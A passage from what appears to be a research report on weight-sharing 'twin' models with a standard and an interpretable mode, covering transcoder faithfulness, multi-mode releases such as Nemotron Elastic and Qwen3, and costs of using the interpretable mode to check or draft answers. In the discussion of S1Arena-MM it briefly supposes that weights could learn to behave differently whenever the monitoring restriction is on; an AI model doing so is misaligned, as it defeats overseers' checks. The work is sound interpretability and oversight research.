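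When researchers replace parts of a finished model, how often the modified model agrees with the original can vary widely. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for a feed-forward layer, trained to produce the same output. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each feature contribute to later layers. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, and the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for transcoders in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on a narrow set of prompts.

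The two modes may still produce the same outputs through different computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model whose circuit is known and finds that the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. Suppose a model works out that Lyon is in France and then that France uses the euro. A substitute that links Lyon directly to the euro gives the same answer, but someone studying it would wrongly predict that changing the model's representation of the country would not affect the answer.

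Olah discusses a stricter penalty called Jacobian matching, which also compares how the outputs change when the inputs change slightly. For example, 2x and x² both equal 4 at x = 2, but their slopes there are 2 and 4, so only the stricter penalty would distinguish them at that point. In a twin, an output penalty misses omitted contributions that cancel each other out. Jacobian matching would detect them if they depend on different inputs, because their slopes wouldn't cancel. It still checks only the inputs used in training, and nobody appears to have tried it on a twin with shared weights.

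Running each layer in a randomly chosen mode on every training pass would constrain the intermediate steps as well. The bridges also mix layers, but between separate sparse and dense models, and they need translators that a twin wouldn't. Quant-Noise, a milder form of mixing with shared weights, worked well, but it wasn't meant to make the network readable.

After such training, researchers could switch one layer at a time to the interpretable mode and measure how much the output changes. This would help show where the discarded computation matters, and would take 32 extra passes per input in a 32-layer model. It could miss cases where two layers compensate for each other, so researchers would also need to switch some layers together.

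The most direct test is to use the interpretable mode to predict what an intervention will do to the standard mode. In the eight-unit layer, switching off unit 4 lowers the score by 0.8 in both modes, provided no other unit replaces it in the interpretable mode, so the prediction is correct. It is also correct when unit 8 has a weight of −30, even though the two modes' scores are then 2.3 and −1.0. In that version, switching off unit 8 raises the standard score by 3.0 but leaves the interpretable score unchanged. Tests that intervene only on the units the interpretable mode keeps can therefore succeed even when it leaves out units that affect the standard score.

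Researchers already test transcoders in a similar way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that they manipulate a transcoder's feature but measure the effect on the original model's output. The bridges passed a small test of this kind, but no published study appears to have run one on two modes that share weights.

In such a study, researchers should make their predictions before running the standard mode, test both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and switch off both the units that the twin keeps and those it discards. They should also repeat the test on an ordinary network with the same restriction added after training. In a single layer, many predictions would succeed without joint training, because both modes already use the same outgoing weights.

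## Models released with more than one mode

Developers have released several models with more than one mode, designed to save memory or time or to let users choose how long a model reasons. None of these modes makes the computation easier to follow, but the releases show what is practical in a finished product, and a few include measurements of how well the main mode kept its performance.

### Gemma 3n

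Gemma 3n is a family of small Google models for phones and laptops. *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025) explains that Google used MatFormer's method to train the larger model, E4B, and a smaller model inside it, E2B, at the same time. According to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*, E2B can run without activating the rest of E4B's parameters. Developers can also extract models of intermediate size by choosing between 8,192 and 16,384 hidden units for each feed-forward layer and skipping some layers.

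Google's model card, *gemma-3n-E4B-it*, lists percentage scores for both sizes. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult four-choice science questions.

| Test | E2B | E4B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 72.2 | 78.6 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 70.2 |
| MMLU | 60.1 | 64.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 40.5 | 50.6 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 75.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.8 | 23.7 |

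The larger model scores about 5 to 10 points higher than the smaller one, except on GPQA Diamond, where both are close to chance. This gap doesn't measure how sharing weights affected either mode, because Google lists no separately trained model of the same size.

The launch version also couldn't switch between the two sizes while running, though Sanseviero and Ballantyne describe switching as a future possibility. Most users would therefore have downloaded just one size. An operator who wants to switch on a twin for particular requests would need software that supports switching.

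### Nemotron Elastic

The chipmaker Nvidia has published better comparisons. In *Nemotron Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) took a finished reasoning model with 12 billion parameters and trained it further so that it also contains models with 9 and 6 billion. They ranked units, attention heads and layers by importance, and trained small networks called routers to choose how many of each to keep at each size. They trained all three sizes over 110 billion tokens to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of the original.

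That frozen copy is a useful baseline for the largest mode, which starts with the same weights and should change little if the smaller sizes aren't being trained. The table gives scores as percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition, and the average also includes its 2024 edition.

| Test | Original 12B | Shared 12B | Separate 9B | Shared 9B | Shared 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 96.5 |
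| AIME 2025 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 | 68.1 |
| GPQA | 65.3 | 63.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 53.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.6 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 61.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.5 | 76.2 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 66.7 |
| Average of six tests | 77.4 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 70.6 |

The largest mode probably lost some knowledge from sharing weights, since its score fell by 2.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 2.0 on GPQA. The averages don't show this loss, partly because a gain of 3.3 points on AIME 2025 offsets much of it. That gain is weaker evidence, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 3.3 points is one problem, while MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions.

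The separate 9-billion-parameter model is a fairly good baseline too, because Nvidia compressed it from the same original using the same mixture of data. There was no separate 6-billion-parameter model.

How often each size was trained also mattered. In the last stage of training, which used long texts, the largest mode scored 72.3% on AIME 2025 and 61.1% on GPQA when the three sizes were trained equally often. Giving the largest mode half of the training samples raised these scores to 75.8% and 63.3%. The smallest mode fell from 55.3% to 53.8% on GPQA and barely changed on AIME. This fits earlier evidence from slimmable networks that the standard mode needs a large and regular share of training.

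*Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, nesting models with 23 and 12 billion inside it. The largest mode scored 78.6% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 78.9% for the original model, and 72.1% on GPQA, compared with 73.1%. The abstract claims that all the nested models match or outperform independently trained baselines of comparable size. But Nvidia never trained the two smaller sizes on their own, so the effect of sharing weights on their scores is unknown.

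### Handing over intermediate results

*Star Elastic* also reports an unusual test of whether two modes are internally compatible. When a language model reads a text, it caches some results for each position so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Taghibakhshi and colleagues gave the same text to the 6-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter modes of Nemotron Elastic and compared the caches. The average cosine similarity was 0.89 for the attention keys and 0.95 for the values.

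They then used the smaller mode to process questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and passed its entire cache to the larger mode, which generated the answers. Accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 90.9% when the larger mode also processed the questions.

The larger mode could evidently use the smaller one's intermediate results directly, whereas the separate sparse and dense models described earlier needed bridges to translate between them. This is a stronger sign of compatibility than agreement between final answers. However, the experiment had no control in which the same sub-network was cut from the original model without joint training, so it doesn't show how much of the compatibility came from training the modes together. The larger mode also did all its own computation while writing, which may have repaired some errors.

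### Releases trained for low precision

In April 2025, Google released versions of its Gemma 3 models that it had trained for 4-bit weights. Yvinec and Culliton (2025), in *Gemma 3 QAT Models*, report that about 5,000 steps of training with rounding, using the original model's probabilities as targets, cut the increase in perplexity caused by rounding by 54%. If rounding alone had raised perplexity from 10 to 12, for example, the trained version would reach 10.92, but they don't give the actual perplexities. The weights of the largest model shrank from 54 to 14.1 gigabytes.

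Google's later models followed the same pattern. *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes a format for phones that stores some parts at 2 bits and keeps the layers Google considers most important for reasoning at higher precision. Google writes that training with rounding gave better quality than rounding a finished model, but doesn't say by how much.

The ordinary models remain available as separate downloads, so neither release requires one set of weights to serve both modes. But both include the specially trained weights in unrounded form. Anyone could therefore measure how well these weights work at full precision and compare them with the original model. This would help answer a question the published experiments on rounding leave open.

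Nvidia combined low precision with nesting. When Taghibakhshi and colleagues rounded most of *Star Elastic* to 4 bits, the largest mode's average accuracy fell by about 4%. Briefly retraining all three sizes reduced the drop to about 2%. One 18.7-gigabyte file then held all three sizes, although the 16-bit version was still a separate file.

### Thinking and non-thinking modes

Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, can write out their reasoning before answering or answer directly. Both modes use the same unrestricted forward pass, so they differ in the text they produce and not in how the layers compute. The models are therefore only a partial analogy for a twin, because they can show whether one set of weights can learn two ways of responding but not whether it can also work when its forward pass is restricted.

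The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen, Alibaba's model team, trained a model that already reasoned at length to answer directly as well. The team fine-tuned it on both kinds of response, with a flag in the prompt to select one. Direct answers began with an empty reasoning block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that only the flagship models went through this stage, and the smaller models learned both modes by imitating the flagships. The combined models could also answer from reasoning that had been cut short, without being trained to do so.

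In July 2025, Qwen split the modes into separate models again. Its documentation lists a new non-thinking model on July 21 and a new thinking model on July 25. The team explained on X, as quoted by VentureBeat, that it had talked with users and would train the two separately "so we can get the best quality possible".

In the largest non-thinking model, the MMLU-Pro score rose from 75.2 to 83.0 and the LiveCodeBench score from 32.9 to 51.8, according to VentureBeat. But the new model also had three more months of development. To isolate the effect of combining modes, Qwen would have had to train a combined model with the improved method as well. The statement is good evidence that the developers believed combining the modes reduced quality, but weak evidence of how much quality was lost.

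The separation didn't last. The vendor listing *Qwen3.5 35B A3B* (2026) describes a hybrid thinking model released on February 24, 2026. DeepInfra's *Qwen3.5 2B*, which reprints Qwen's description, confirms that Qwen3.5 models support both modes. By November 2026, combined models were common. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested 21 open models that accept images or other media and found an official thinking mode in 13, including Qwen3.8-27B, two of Google's Gemma 4 models and one of Nvidia's. Qwen may have found a way to avoid the loss of quality, or decided that having one model was worth the loss, but no published comparison appears to settle which.

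The two modes of a combined model can perform very differently. *Sanzaru* (2026) ran Qwen-3.8-Flash on a bomb puzzle that teams of models have to solve together. Teams succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap.

*S1Arena-MM* also found that the prompt for a mode can affect accuracy even when the model writes no reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 models answer immediately whether they receive the thinking prompt followed by an empty thought or the ordinary prompt with thinking off, but their accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the thinking prompt. If a small difference in the prompt can have this effect, a twin's weights could plausibly learn to respond to the restriction itself and behave differently whenever it is on.

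These releases show that developers can keep several modes in one product. The releases rarely include enough evidence to tell how much the extra modes reduce performance, because developers seldom train and publish a single-mode model for comparison. *Nemotron Elastic* comes closest to providing this comparison, but its modes differ only in size.

### Ways to use an interpretable mode

The amount of computation a twin adds in use depends on how often it runs. Suppose an interpretable run takes three times as much computation as a standard one. Keeping only the K largest activations wouldn't take that much by itself, but an operator might also record activations and trace how units affect one another.

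| Use | Mode that writes the answer | Added computation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | Interpretable | 200% | A competent twin |
| On for the 5% of requests with the highest stakes | Interpretable | 10% | A competent twin |
| Rerunning a random 5% of requests as a check | Standard | 15% | Agreement between modes |
| Drafting text that the standard mode verifies | Standard | About 400% | Agreement between modes |

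Rerunning requests in the interpretable mode as a check adds more compute than using that mode instead of the standard one, because the standard mode has already run. If the interpretable mode takes three times as much compute, checking 5% of requests adds 15% (0.05 × 3), while answering them only in the interpretable mode adds 10% (0.05 × 2).

If the interpretable mode is always on, the developer could have trained only that mode. Joint training would make sense only if it improved the restricted mode, as it appeared to do in some of the slimmable networks.

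Selective use is easier to justify, but it sends the requests where mistakes matter most to the weaker mode. Suppose the standard mode is wrong on 4% of them and the interpretable mode on 8%. Out of 1,000 requests, reviewers would have to catch 40 errors to match the standard mode's accuracy. They may not, since the people in the decision-tree survey often accepted wrong answers that came with a clear explanation. The operator also has to recognize a high-stakes request before answering it.

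Random checks leave the answers unchanged, but they are more likely to catch common problems than rare ones. If a problem affects n requests, the chance that a 5% sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5% for a single request, 51% for 14 and 95% for 59. A service with a million requests a day would rerun 50,000 of them. If the two modes disagreed on 10% of ordinary requests, reviewers would face 5,000 disagreements a day, most of them harmless.

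To check an answer, the interpretable mode has to process the request again from the beginning. Reusing the standard mode's cache, as in the GSM8K experiment, would save computation, but the interpretable run would then depend on results from the unrestricted pass, and people could no longer trace its answer back to the request. The interpretable mode can, however, process the standard mode's answer instead of generating its own, and compute the probability of each token. This takes less time because the model can process all the tokens at once, and it shows where in the answer the modes diverge.

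### Drafting with one mode and verifying with the other

*Star Elastic* already splits a single response between modes. Taghibakhshi and colleagues found that generating the reasoning with the 23-billion-parameter mode and the answer with the 30-billion-parameter mode gave the best balance of accuracy and speed over a wide range of time budgets. But the larger mode doesn't check each token of the reasoning, so errors can carry over into the answer.

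In speculative decoding, one model drafts several tokens and another checks them all in a single pass. If the drafting model gives a token probability q and the checking model gives it p, the checking model accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the drafting model gave less probability than it did.

Suppose the standard mode gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the interpretable draft gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The standard mode accepts "dog" every time and "cat" three quarters of the time, replacing each rejected "cat" with "dog". "Cat" then appears in the final text with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as if the standard mode had written it alone. The acceptance rate is 80%, which is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

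A poor draft therefore can't make the answers worse, but it can make them slow. With an 80% acceptance rate and four drafted tokens, each round produces on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.36 tokens

if acceptances are independent. Checking the draft takes about as long as one standard pass, since loading the weights usually takes most of the time. If each drafting pass takes d times as long as a standard pass, a round takes 4d + 1, so drafting saves time only when d is below about 0.59. At d = 3, the text takes 3.9 times as long as it would with the standard mode alone. The arithmetic grows even more, to about five times as much, because the standard mode still has to process every drafted token.

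LayerSkip saves some computation when checking a draft, because the check continues from the layer where the draft stopped. A model whose interpretable mode restricts every layer can't reuse computation this way, since each mode needs its own full pass.

Drafting is also limited as a way to understand the standard mode. When a token is accepted, both modes assigned it a reasonably high probability, but possibly through different computations. Rejected tokens may be more useful to reviewers because they mark where the unrestricted computation changed the text.

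An operator who wants interpretable answers could reverse the roles, with the standard mode drafting and the interpretable mode checking. The text would then follow the interpretable mode's probabilities exactly, so that mode would only need to be competent, and its agreement with the standard mode would affect only the speed. At the same acceptance rate, a round would take 4 units of time for drafting and 3 for checking, and would produce 3.36 tokens. That is about 2.1 units per token, compared with 3 if the interpretable mode wrote everything itself.
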